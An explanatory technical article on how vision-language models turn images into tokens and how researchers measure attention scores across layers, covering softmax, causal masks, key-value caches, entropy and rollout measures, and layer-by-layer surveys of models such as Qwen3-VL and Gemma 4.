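# What attention scores across layers reveal about how vision-language models use images and text

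## How a vision-language model takes in an image, and what an attention score is

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. Given a photograph and a question, it writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It processes the photograph as a sequence of tokens too. At every layer, it computes attention scores, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. Anyone who has the model's weights can record these scores. Researchers use them to infer which part of an image an answer relies on, whether the model has made something up, and whether somebody has tampered with the image or the model. How reliable these inferences are depends a good deal on what the scores are, which is easiest to see by following one image through one model.

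### From pixels to a sequence of tokens

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides vision-language models into three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model, and a mechanism that connects the two. This mechanism is usually a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into ones the language model can take as input.

Qwen3-VL, an open model family that Alibaba's Qwen team described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), follows this plan. Suppose a user gives its eight-billion-parameter version (Qwen3-VL-8B) a photograph of a kitchen table, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, and asks what colour the mug is. The encoder first cuts the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 40 columns and 30 rows, or 1,200 patches. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) lists this patch size for a newer model whose encoder was taken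 from Qwen3-VL. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each vector can take in information from all the others. The projector then merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one, leaving 300 image tokens, each representing a region of 32 by 32 pixels.

An image token stands only loosely for its patch of the image, because the encoder has mixed its vector with vectors from the whole picture. The token at the mug's position may contain information about the table, and tokens elsewhere may contain information about the mug. An attention map drawn over the photograph shows which grid positions receive attention, not what the vectors at those positions contain.

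The number of image tokens varies widely between models. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that many attention studies still use, has a CLIP encoder, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026), and produces 576 tokens per image. Its successor, LLaVA-OneVision, produces up to 7,290. Google's Gemma 3 condenses every image to 256 tokens, according to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), while Gemma 4 has a maximum that can range from 70 to 1,120. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. Instead, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single matrix that maps raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels straight into the language model. Each image token in that model therefore starts out with information from only its own patch.

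In the kitchen example, the language model receives one sequence: the system prompt (standing instructions, say 25 tokens), the 300 image tokens, and the question, say 15 tokens. These 340 tokens pass through the model's layers as vectors, and a token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, and a hidden state contains 4,096 numbers (*Where Vision Becomes Text*, 2026). A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a layer. After the heads, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The heads are therefore the only components in which tokens interact, and Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) start from this fact in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*. Any information about the mug in a question token's hidden state must have come through a head.

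Qwen3-VL has another route for image information to enter the language model. It adds features from three levels of the encoder directly to the hidden states in the language model's first three layers. The language model's attention scores don't measure this step.

### Queries, keys, values and the softmax

Each head multiplies a token's hidden state by three learned matrices and so produces three vectors. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value is what the token passes on. For a token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, the head takes the product of the query of $i$ with the key of $j$ and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length $d$. The result is the attention logit $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then turns a token's logits into attention scores $a_{ij}$:

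$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the values, each weighted by its score: $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, in the notation of *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026). Researchers say that one token "attends to" or "reads" another when the second token's value enters this sum with a weight above zero.

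This example shows how the softmax behaves when a token can read four tokens, A to D, with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0. The last column gives the scores after adding a fifth token, E, with a logit of 1.

| Token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Score | Score once E has joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| D | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
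| E | 1 | 2.72 | – | 0.18 |

Token A's logit is only 1 higher than B's, but A's score is almost three times B's because the softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between scores. A token's score also depends on the other tokens' logits, so adding token E lowers A's score from 0.61 to 0.50 even though A's logit stays the same.

The scores of one token in one head must also sum to 1 (the 0.99 in the table is due to rounding). If all four logits were −10, so that no key matched the query, each token would still get 0.25. The softmax therefore distributes all of a head's attention even when none of the tokens are useful. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes how the surplus often collects on a few tokens, called attention sinks. In text the sink is usually the first token, and image tokens can also be sinks.

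A sink adds little to a head's output if its value is close to zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) includes a proof that a head that places its whole score on one token outputs exactly zero only when that token's value is zero. In trained models, the first token's value tends to be near zero, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*. Because the score is a weight applied to the value, a token with a score of 0.9 and a near-zero value can contribute less than a token with a score of 0.05 and a large value.

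The last token of the kitchen question has 340 attention scores in each of 36 × 32 = 1,152 heads, or about 390,000 in all. Any statement that the model "attends to the mug" summarises some selection of these scores.

### The causal mask and the order of the prompt

The sum in the softmax formula runs only over tokens up to and including $i$, because in training a language model must predict each token from only the tokens before it. The causal mask enforces this by setting the logit to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, later tokens get a score of exactly 0.

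This restriction is natural for text, but when a prompt includes an image, it means that the order of the prompt decides whether the image tokens can read the question. Most model cards (the pages on which developers document a model) recommend placing the image first, according to *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026). In that order no image token can read the question, so the representations of the image stay the same whatever the user asks, as *Seeing is Understanding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. The 300 kitchen tokens, for example, have identical hidden states at all 36 layers for "what colour is the mug?" and "is the window open?". Any selection that depends on the question has to happen later, when the attention heads process the question and answer tokens.

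Putting the question before the image changes how the model represents the image, but it lowered accuracy in four of the five models that Abhinandan and colleagues tested. The fifth, Gemma 3 27B, showed no real difference. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they compared the hidden states of the image tokens with those the model produces from the image alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. With the image first, the average was 0.91, and they attribute the small difference from 1 to the system prompt. With the question first, it fell to 0.86 on average and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. On NaturalBench, which gives credit only for answering a whole group of linked questions correctly, the model scored 35.1% with the image first and 27.0% with the question first. Image-first prompts are therefore the sensible default, and most studies of attention examine image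 tokens that the question has not influenced.

### Prefill, decoding and the key-value cache

A model works through a request in two stages: prefill, in which it processes the whole prompt in a single pass, and decoding, in which it generates the answer token by token. *Make Your LVLM KV Cache More Lightweight* (Chen, Guo and Zimmermann, 2026) describes how decoding builds on prefill. For each new token, the model computes a query, a key and a value at every layer, and compares the query with the keys of all tokens so far. It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step.

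The cache is large, and most of it holds keys and values for image tokens. The language model inside Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by four heads. The heads still have separate queries, and therefore separate scores. Each key and each value has 128 numbers, so the 36 layers store 2 × 8 × 128 × 36 = 73,728 numbers per token. That is about 25 million numbers for the kitchen prompt, where 300 of the 340 tokens are image tokens. LLaVA-OneVision has 7,290 image tokens, so its cache is much larger and the image takes up even more of it.

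Storing the keys and values does not reduce accuracy, because the causal mask makes a token's hidden state at any layer depend only on itself and earlier tokens. The words of the answer come after the image and the question, so the cached keys and values of the image and question tokens stay fixed from the end of prefill to the last word of the answer.

The image's keys stay fixed during an answer, so if the tokens of the first sentence place 20% of their attention on the image and those of the fifth sentence 8%, the drop comes from changes in the queries and in the number of keys that compete in the softmax, which grows by one with each new token. Token E in the table is a small example of this. Tokens late in an answer can also use the image's content while placing little attention on the image. The question tokens could attend to the image during prefill, and an answer token can pick up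 that information from them, or from earlier tokens of the answer, without attending to any image tokens.

### Designs that change what a token can read

Everything so far assumes that image and text tokens share one sequence, that the causal mask applies throughout, and that every layer computes full softmax attention. Each of these assumptions fails in some recent models.

Some designs change only the mask. Wang and colleagues removed the minus infinities that stop image tokens from attending to the question, then fine-tuned models with the new mask. Performance rose by 6.2% on average across 12 benchmarks and three underlying language models. Answer tokens still follow the usual causal mask, so the cache stays fixed during decoding. A milder change lifts the mask only among image tokens. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) proposes this because a causal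 mask stops image tokens from attending to later ones, although the parts of an image have no natural order. Gemma 3 already lifts the mask within each image, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Cross-attention keeps image tokens out of the text sequence. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) describe inserting image tokens into that sequence as the dominant approach and cross-attention as the more efficient one. In their streaming-video test, a cross-attention model could keep up with 6.8 frames a second, compared with 1.2 for an otherwise similar model with inserted tokens. MOSS-VL, from August 2026, uses cross-attention in 12 of its 48 layers, one in every four. In those layers, the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image tokens. The other 36 layers process text alone. The model can add keys and values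 for new video frames in the middle of an answer without recomputing the old ones.

A score means something different in such a model because the softmax in a cross-attention layer runs over the image only. A text token's scores in that layer therefore sum to 1 over the image, even if it is irrelevant to the next word. A separate learned gate scales what the layer adds to the hidden state. Total attention from text to the image, a common measure in models like LLaVA, would be 1 in 12 layers of MOSS-VL and 0 in the other 36, for every prompt.

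Sliding-window layers limit how far back a token can attend. Gemma 3 has five of these local layers, each with a window of 1,024 tokens, for every global layer that covers the whole sequence. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* lists layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 as the global ones in the 4B version. With one 256-token image and a short question, the whole input fits in the window at first. As the model generates a long answer, the image moves out of the window, and then only the global layers can attend to it directly. Attention to the image, averaged over all layers, would then fall because of the window, regardless of the answer's content. Gemma 4 keeps the ratio of five local layers to one global layer (four to one in its smallest version). The global layers of its larger versions also reuse keys as values, so the same vector is used to match a token and to supply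 the information it passes on.

According to Qwen's model card, the 9B version of Qwen3.5, a 2026 successor to Qwen3-VL, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax attention layer eight times. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a fixed-size memory that each token updates in turn and later tokens read. It doesn't compare a query with a list of separate keys, so, as *TokenGate* (2026) notes, it has no attention weights. Only the softmax layers have a key-value cache.

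The layers without attention scores seem to be very important to the model's predictions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training such models, reports that removing the linear layers (the DeltaNet type) multiplies perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. The comparison is crude because there are three times as many linear layers, and it measures text prediction, not the use of images. Even so, only eight of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-9B produce attention scores, and the first of these is the fourth layer. The text tokens can therefore take in information from the image during the first three layers without producing any scores.

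## How attention scores are turned into measurements

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Given a prompt with 35 system tokens, 576 image tokens and 40 question tokens, each head computes a score for every pair of those 651 tokens. That makes about 434 million scores, counting the zeros that the causal mask produces, before the model generates any text. To reduce them to a heat map or a few numbers, researchers have to decide which tokens' attention to read, which heads and layers to combine, and what to divide the result by. Two studies of the same model can reach different conclusions because they made different choices.

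### Whose attention, and in which heads and layers

Under the causal mask, only the last token of the prompt can attend to the whole prompt, so Kang and colleagues treat its query as representing the whole sentence, even when that token is only a full stop. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, measure attention from the starting answer token, a fixed marker from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, add up the attention from all question tokens during prefill and from the generated tokens during decoding. Summing over the question gives attention from words like "the" the same weight as attention from words like "mug".

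Averaging attention over the generated tokens covers the whole answer, but it makes the result depend on the answer's length. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) averages over every generated token, all heads and all layers. When models were asked to count stars on altered flags, more specific prompts shifted attention from the prompt's text towards the answer so far. However, the most specific prompt also asked for the coordinates of every star, which makes the answer longer. Some of the shift could come from having more generated tokens to attend to.

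Most studies then average over heads. If $Q$ is the set of $n$ tokens whose attention the researcher reads, and each layer has $H$ heads, the average attention that token $j$ receives in layer $\ell$ is

$$m^{(\ell)}_j = \frac{1}{nH}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

This average can hide what a few heads do. If three of LLaVA's 1,024 heads put half of their attention on the mug and the rest put 0.001 there, the average over all heads is only 0.0025. Kang and colleagues found that the average map of LLaVA-1.5-7B was sparse and noisy, while some individual heads, such as the 24th head of layer 14, consistently picked out the object a phrase described. They selected such heads by keeping those that place at least 0.24 of their attention on the image, then choosing the ones whose maps were most compact across 1,000 image-text pairs. Three heads were enough to locate objects about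 as well as some models fine-tuned for the task.

The average over all heads is sometimes informative, though. In the examples in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), the map averaged over all heads concentrates on the described object. So does the average of only the 20 highest-ranked heads, but the average of the remaining heads largely does not. Both studies therefore trace the signal to a small minority of heads, but their results differ on whether it remains after averaging over all heads.

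Layers raise the same problem. Zhang and colleagues keep the layers separate and pick one using a small held-out set of questions. It also matters which network the layers belong to. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* that attention to a target object peaks between layers 7 and 15 of LLaVA-OneVision, which their appendix shows are layers of the vision encoder. They average the language model's attention over all its layers and use the result to weight maps taken from each encoder layer in turn. The paper nonetheless likens the peak to middle-layer findings from studies of LLaVA's language model, a different network.

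### Shares, and what to divide them by

The simplest measurement is the attention share, the total attention that a group $G$ of tokens receives. Dividing it by the number of tokens in the group gives the share per token:

$$\alpha_G = \sum_{j \in G} m_j, \qquad \epsilon_G = \frac{\alpha_G}{|G|}$$

In *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call the total share of attention that one type of token receives its attention allocation, and the average per token its attention efficiency. From the third layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B on, the system prompt received 85% of the attention, and each of its tokens received on average 472 times as much as an image token. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) still uses the share, and some detectors of hallucinated objects sum the image's share over several layers.

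In an invented case with the 651 tokens above, the system prompt gets a 0.70 share of the attention, the image 0.10 and the question 0.20. The average share per token is 0.70 / 35 = 0.020 for the system prompt, 0.10 / 576 = 0.00017 for the image and 0.20 / 40 = 0.005 for the question. The average image token therefore gets about 0.9% as much attention as the average system token.

Both numbers depend on things that have little to do with the image's content, so they don't show that the model neglects the image. If a model used 7,290 image tokens and the image's share stayed at 0.10, the share per token would be almost 13 times lower. Most of the system prompt's share may also fall on its first token, which tends to act as a sink. Merlo and colleagues set attention to the first token to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. If that token held 0.60 of the 0.70 in the example, this step would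 raise the image's share from 0.10 to 0.25 with no change in the model.

To ask where in the image the attention goes, researchers usually ignore the text and rescale the image's scores to sum to 1. With $S$ image tokens, the share of a region $R$ relative to uniform attention is

$$\tilde m_j = \frac{m_j}{\alpha_{\text{img}}}, \qquad r_R = \frac{\sum_{j \in R}\tilde m_j}{|R|/S}$$

One measure divides a region's attention by the amount its size alone would predict, so a value of 1 means the two are equal. *ConFoThinking* (2026) uses a version of this, dividing a region's attention by the mean over the image. Zhang and colleagues compare the attention inside the correct box with the average over all boxes of the same size. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) compares attention divided by region size inside an object with the same measure outside it.

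Larger objects score higher unless the measurement corrects for their area. Merlo and colleagues divide attention on the target by attention on everything else, without correcting for area. If attention were spread evenly, a target covering 10% of the image would score 0.11 and one covering 20% would score 0.25. They found lower ratios in one of their two datasets and list target size as one possible reason.

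### How concentrated the attention is

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, wanted to test whether sharp attention maps go with correct answers, so they needed a number for sharpness. They average over heads and answer tokens, rescale within the image, and compute the spatial entropy of each layer:

$$H_s = -\sum_{j=1}^{S}\tilde m_j \ln \tilde m_j$$

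The entropy $H_s$ is 0 when one image token has all the attention and $\ln S$ (6.36 for 576 tokens) when all $S$ tokens have the same amount. This maximum grows with the number of tokens, so *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides the entropy by it to get a value between 0 and 1. The paper also converts the entropy into an effective number of attended patches, which is $e^{H_s}$ in this notation.

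Suppose that in the invented case two of the 576 image tokens each hold 30% of the in-image attention, and the other 574 share the remaining 40% evenly. Each of the two contributes $-0.3 \ln 0.3 = 0.36$ to the entropy, and the 574 together contribute 2.91. The total is about 3.6, the same as if attention were spread evenly over about 38 tokens. Without the two tokens, the remaining attention is uniform and its entropy is $\ln 574$, about 6.35. Whether the map counts as focused or diffuse therefore depends on two tokens. In real models, image tokens that receive high attention regardless of the question can have this effect.

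Kang and colleagues also use the name "spatial entropy", but for a different quantity. They mark every image token with above-average attention, group marked tokens that touch (diagonally too), and compute the entropy of the groups' sizes:

$$H_{\text{regions}} = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\text{tokens in group } i}{\text{all marked tokens}}$$

The two can rank the same maps in opposite orders:

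| Attention within the image | Spatial entropy (Mann and colleagues) | Effective number of tokens | Entropy of region sizes (Kang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate tokens hold 60%, the rest is even | 3.6 | 38 | 0.69 |
| Even over a solid block of 100 tokens | 4.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Even over the other 574 tokens | 6.35 | 574 | 0 |

If a large object fills the block of 100 tokens, the second map outlines it perfectly, but token-by-token entropy still rates that map as less focused than the one with two stray peaks. The entropy of region sizes ranks these two maps correctly, but it also gives its best possible score to the almost uniform map in the last row. This flaw matters less in practice because diffuse maps are usually noisy and break up into many small groups. Even so, a reader who sees "low spatial entropy" in a paper has to check which formula was used.

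Mann and colleagues also count separate attended regions. They keep the image tokens that make up the top 30% of attention, group those that share an edge, and subtract 1 from the number of groups $K$:

$$C = K - 1$$

A single patch of attention therefore gives 0. In the example, the two equal peaks pass the threshold, so $C$ is 1 if they lie apart and 0 if they are neighbours. The other 574 tokens do not affect $C$.

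Stray peaks also distort the regional share. Suppose the mug covers 24 of the 576 tokens. If both peaks lie elsewhere, the mug's share relative to uniform is 0.40, even though the model attends to it as much as to any other ordinary part of the picture. If one peak falls on the mug, the figure is 7.6. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) raises a related objection, that the same-size-box comparison ignores how attention is spread inside the box. One strongly attended token in a lesion isn't enough when the question requires looking at the whole lesion.

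One remedy is to compare the map with the model's map for another question. Zhang and colleagues run the same image with the instruction "Write a general description of the image" and divide the first map by the second, token by token. A token that gets 30% of the attention both times has a ratio of 1 and no longer stands out. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) applies the same idea to satellite and aerial images and adds a small constant to the denominator. Dividing by a tiny number can exaggerate small changes in attention. A background token that goes from 0.00001 to 0.00005 has a ratio of 5, while a token on the mug that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has a ratio of only 2.

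Merlo and colleagues instead average the vision encoder's maps over their whole dataset, subtract this average from each image's map and keep only the positive values. This removes patterns that the encoder produces regardless of the image. It probably also removes some real attention to places where objects usually are, such as the centre.

### Change from one layer to the next

Attention maps differ between layers, and some studies measure the change itself. Mann and colleagues subtract the previous layer's entropy, so a negative result means that attention has become more concentrated. Others use the Hellinger distance between two maps:

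$$\Delta H_s^{(\ell)} = H_s^{(\ell)} - H_s^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad D^{(\ell)} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_j \sqrt{\tilde m_j^{(\ell)}\,\tilde m_j^{(\ell+1)}}}$$

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that don't overlap. The entropy difference doesn't show whether attention has moved to different tokens. If the two peaks in the example moved to two different tokens in the next layer, the entropy would stay at 3.6 and the difference would be 0, but the Hellinger distance would be 0.74.

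*Seeing Right but Saying Wrong* (2026) uses the distance to find the layer at which attention shifts most. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026) instead compares every layer with the last one to measure how close the map already is to its final form. Neither measurement shows whether a change is useful, since a shift from the mug to a sink counts as much as a shift from a sink to the mug.

### Following attention through several layers

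All of these measures treat each layer's scores separately, so they miss image information that reaches an answer token by way of the question tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to account for such indirect routes. A transformer adds each layer's attention output to the hidden state that was already there (the residual connection). Rollout therefore mixes the head-averaged attention matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for what a token keeps of itself, and multiplies the results from the bottom layer up:

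$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}R^{(\ell-1)}$$

with $R^{(1)} = A^{(1)}$. Suppose a question token places 0.40 of its attention on the mug in layer 1, and an answer token places 0.50 on that question token in layer 2 and never attends to the mug itself. The answer token's raw score for the mug is 0 in both layers. Rollout gives (0.50 / 2) × (0.40 / 2) = 0.05.

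Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer text model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the prediction changed. At the last layer, the size of this change had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. In a different model, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, raw attention and rollout both correlated weakly (0.09 and 0.13) with a gradient-based measure of importance.

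Neither test used a model with a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the first tokens in such models, because every later token can attend to them. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model with image input, large artefacts appeared on the last two image patches instead, perhaps also because of the mask.

Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection always matter equally, and it ignores the values and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" to mean only what rollout computes, not what happens to the hidden states.

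Influence can still be concentrated in a few tokens when it is traced through all the layers. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on raw scores from single layers, and traces each token's relevance through the whole network. For an all-black image, fewer than 10% of the image tokens still accounted for more than half of the relevance.

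### Weighting scores by values or gradients

Since a large score on a small value adds little, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes to measure the length of the vector that a token really contributes:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value after the head's output matrix transforms it. In the running example, the two peaks together receive 0.06 of all attention, and the other 574 image tokens together receive 0.04. If the transformed values have length 0.2 for the peaks and 2 for the rest, the weighted totals are 0.012 and 0.08. The peaks' share of the image total falls from 60% to 13%.

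Real models don't always fit this pattern. Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024), in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, applied the measure to the last text token in InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, and the first five input tokens still scored far higher than the others at every layer. *Focus Matters* (2026) examines the quarter of image tokens that receive the least attention. These tokens don't dominate the output, but their values contribute more than their small share of attention suggests. *CONDUIT* (2026) combines attention with value length to rank cached image tokens. However, length doesn't capture direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out.

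Gradients bring in the model's output. The gradient of an output with respect to a score is the rate at which the output changes as the score changes, so the product of score and gradient roughly estimates what the output would lose without that score. With $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, Tang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues respectively compute

$$I^{(\ell)} = \left|\sum_h A^{(\ell,h)} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\right|, \qquad G^{(\ell,h)} = A^{(\ell,h)} \odot \max\!\left(0, \frac{\partial v}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\right)$$

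In these formulas, $\mathcal{L}$ is the task loss, and $v$ is the log-probability of the model's own most likely first token. A peak with a score of 0.03 and a gradient of 0.1 gets a value of 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, while a mug token with a score of 0.001 and a gradient of 8 gets 0.001 × 8 = 0.008.

The treatment of negative gradients changes what the measure picks up. Tang and colleagues take the absolute value, so a token that counts against the answer ranks as high as one that supports it. Heads with opposite effects can also cancel. Zhang and colleagues discard negative gradients because they regard the tokens behind them as distractions. Tang and colleagues also average $I$ over all pairs of tokens between two groups. On 500 images, this average showed little contribution from the image tokens and a great deal from the system prompt, much as the raw scores did. However, a gradient describes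 only very small changes to one score, and in a softmax, changing one score also changes the others.

### When the scores are out of reach

Models usually run with fast attention code such as FlashAttention, which processes the scores in small blocks, discards each block after use, and returns the heads' output without the scores. Methods that need scores from inside the language model therefore lose some of the speed. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (2024) gives compatibility with FlashAttention as a reason to select image tokens before they reach the language model.

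Researchers can switch to slower code that keeps the full matrices, but the memory this takes grows with the square of the prompt's length. At two bytes per score, the 651-token prompt needs about 0.9 gigabytes. A prompt with 7,290 image tokens would need about 111 gigabytes with the same number of heads. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) left a benchmark of very high-resolution images out of its attention analysis because of how much memory it would need. Researchers who need only one token's scores can avoid most of this memory use by recomputing them from the token's query and the cached keys, but rollout requires the full matrices.

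Layers without softmax attention have no attention matrix to record, however much memory is available. Three of every four layers in Qwen3.5-9B are of this kind, so an average "over all layers" covers only a quarter of the model, and rollout has no matrix to multiply at the rest.

Outsiders also can't read attention scores in models that companies offer only through an interface that returns text. Zhang and colleagues tested the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on small details, but had to study attention in four open models. Sengupta and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL partly because researchers can inspect their internals. Many of the open models in these studies are small. Mann and colleagues used models with three to seven billion parameters, and Merlo and colleagues picked the half-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision because it was small enough to analyze in detail.

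## Surveys of where attention goes, layer by layer

The simplest studies run a model as usual, record its attention scores and compare them across layers or across the tokens of an answer. Most of the studies below do this, and several also test the effect of blocking, removing or strengthening attention.

### From the first layers to the last

Chen and colleagues found that image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B receive little attention from the third layer on, and later surveys found a similar decline in other models. *Look on Demand* (2026) examines attention from the first generated token in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B, on a subset of the ScienceQA benchmark. Image tokens far outnumbered text tokens, but they received most of the total attention only in the early layers. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* reports that image attention falls sharply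 in deeper layers when a model interprets an image, but stays high throughout when it generates one.

Attention to the image doesn't always decline in deeper layers, even for questions about images. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), generated tokens attended to the image mainly in shallow layers on CV-Bench 3D, a test of spatial understanding. On OCR-Bench, which tests reading text in images, attention to the image stayed high through the middle and deep layers.

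Some accounts of the typical profile also describe attention partly returning to the image in the middle or later layers, but whether this return appears depends on the measure. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, measured the highest attention to the image from any head in each layer. In Qwen3-VL-4B (36 layers) and Qwen3-VL-32B, this maximum peaked in the intermediate layers and was much lower in the early and late ones on all four benchmarks they plotted.

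The average attention that heads place on the image can fall with depth even while the maximum across heads peaks in the middle layers. Suppose each of the 32 heads in an early layer places 0.20 of its attention on the image, so the average and the maximum are both 0.20. If two heads in a middle layer each place 0.70 there and the other 30 each place 0.05, the average drops to 0.09 but the maximum rises to 0.70.

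Wei and colleagues, who weighted attention by the length of the value vectors, also found growth in the middle of the network. In InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, the last text token's weighted attention grew through the middle and later layers and dropped in the last few. The pattern was almost the same in all 50 randomly chosen heatmaps. However, these heatmaps cover attention to all earlier tokens, and the first five tokens dominate them, so they are weak evidence that attention returns to the image.

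Wei and colleagues base their four phases on a different measurement, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of image tokens and text tokens, using 400 images from each of two datasets. Similarity rose in the first layers, dipped between about layers 3 and 10, rose quickly again and fell at the end. They interpret this as the model aligning the two kinds of token, processing each separately, mixing them, and preparing the output. As a check, they converted the image tokens' hidden states into words at every layer. The recall of words from human captions rose from 0.1 to 0.39 between layers 10 and 32, then began to fall. However, hidden states can become more similar without any exchange between image and text, for example if every token gains the same component.

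### Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5

In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) surveyed ten models on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images. The object each question asks about covers only 0.3 to 0.4% of the image tokens. At each layer, they averaged the question tokens' attention over all heads and checked whether the most-attended image token lay on the object. The table gives the percentage of images where it did, at each model's best layer and at one late layer. It also gives the share of the question's attention that goes to the text sink, a text token that draws attention regardless of its content.

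| Model | Share on the text sink | On the object, best layer | On the object, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 80% | 0% (layer 30 of 36) |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 75% | 75% | 0% (layer 27 of 28) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65% | 62% | 14% (layer 30 of 36) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 66% | 0% (layer 43 of 48) |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 22% | 24% | 0% (layer 28 of 35) |
| Pixtral-12B | 49% | 0% | 0% (layer 27 of 40) |

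In the first quarter of the layers, where summed attention to the image tends to be high, the most-attended token was on the object in at most 9% of images in every model. The rate first reached 20% between layers 9 and 17, except in Pixtral-12B, where it never did. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it peaked around the middle of the network and later fell to zero, as a few image tokens that receive attention regardless of the question overtook those on the object. The best-layer figures somewhat overstate performance, because choosing the best layer requires knowing where the objects are. But they show that attention averaged over all heads can locate small objects in recent models at the right layer.

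The text sink also limits the image's share of attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the sink takes 74% of the question's attention, which leaves at most 26% for the image and all other text.

Gemma 4's attention profile differs between its full-attention and sliding-window layers. Only seven or eight layers, depending on the version, have full attention, and the question tokens can attend to the text sink only in those layers. Gemma 4 also locates objects in those layers. In the sliding-window layer that the table lists for each Gemma model, the most-attended image token was never on the object. Most of the layers are sliding-window layers, so an average over all layers could hide the localisation.

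In *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, in which only every fourth layer has softmax attention. For about 6,200 captioned images, they averaged each phrase's attention over heads and compared the most-attended image tokens with the outline of the object the phrase describes. The overlap (1 is a perfect match) was 0.16 at layer 4, 0.20 at layer 8, and 0.21 or 0.22 at layers 12, 16 and 20. The single most-attended token was on the object for 32% of phrases at layer 4 and for 40 to 43% at the later layers. These results vary much less across layers than those for Qwen3-VL, but the tests differ too, and image information can also move through the layers without softmax attention, which produce no scores.

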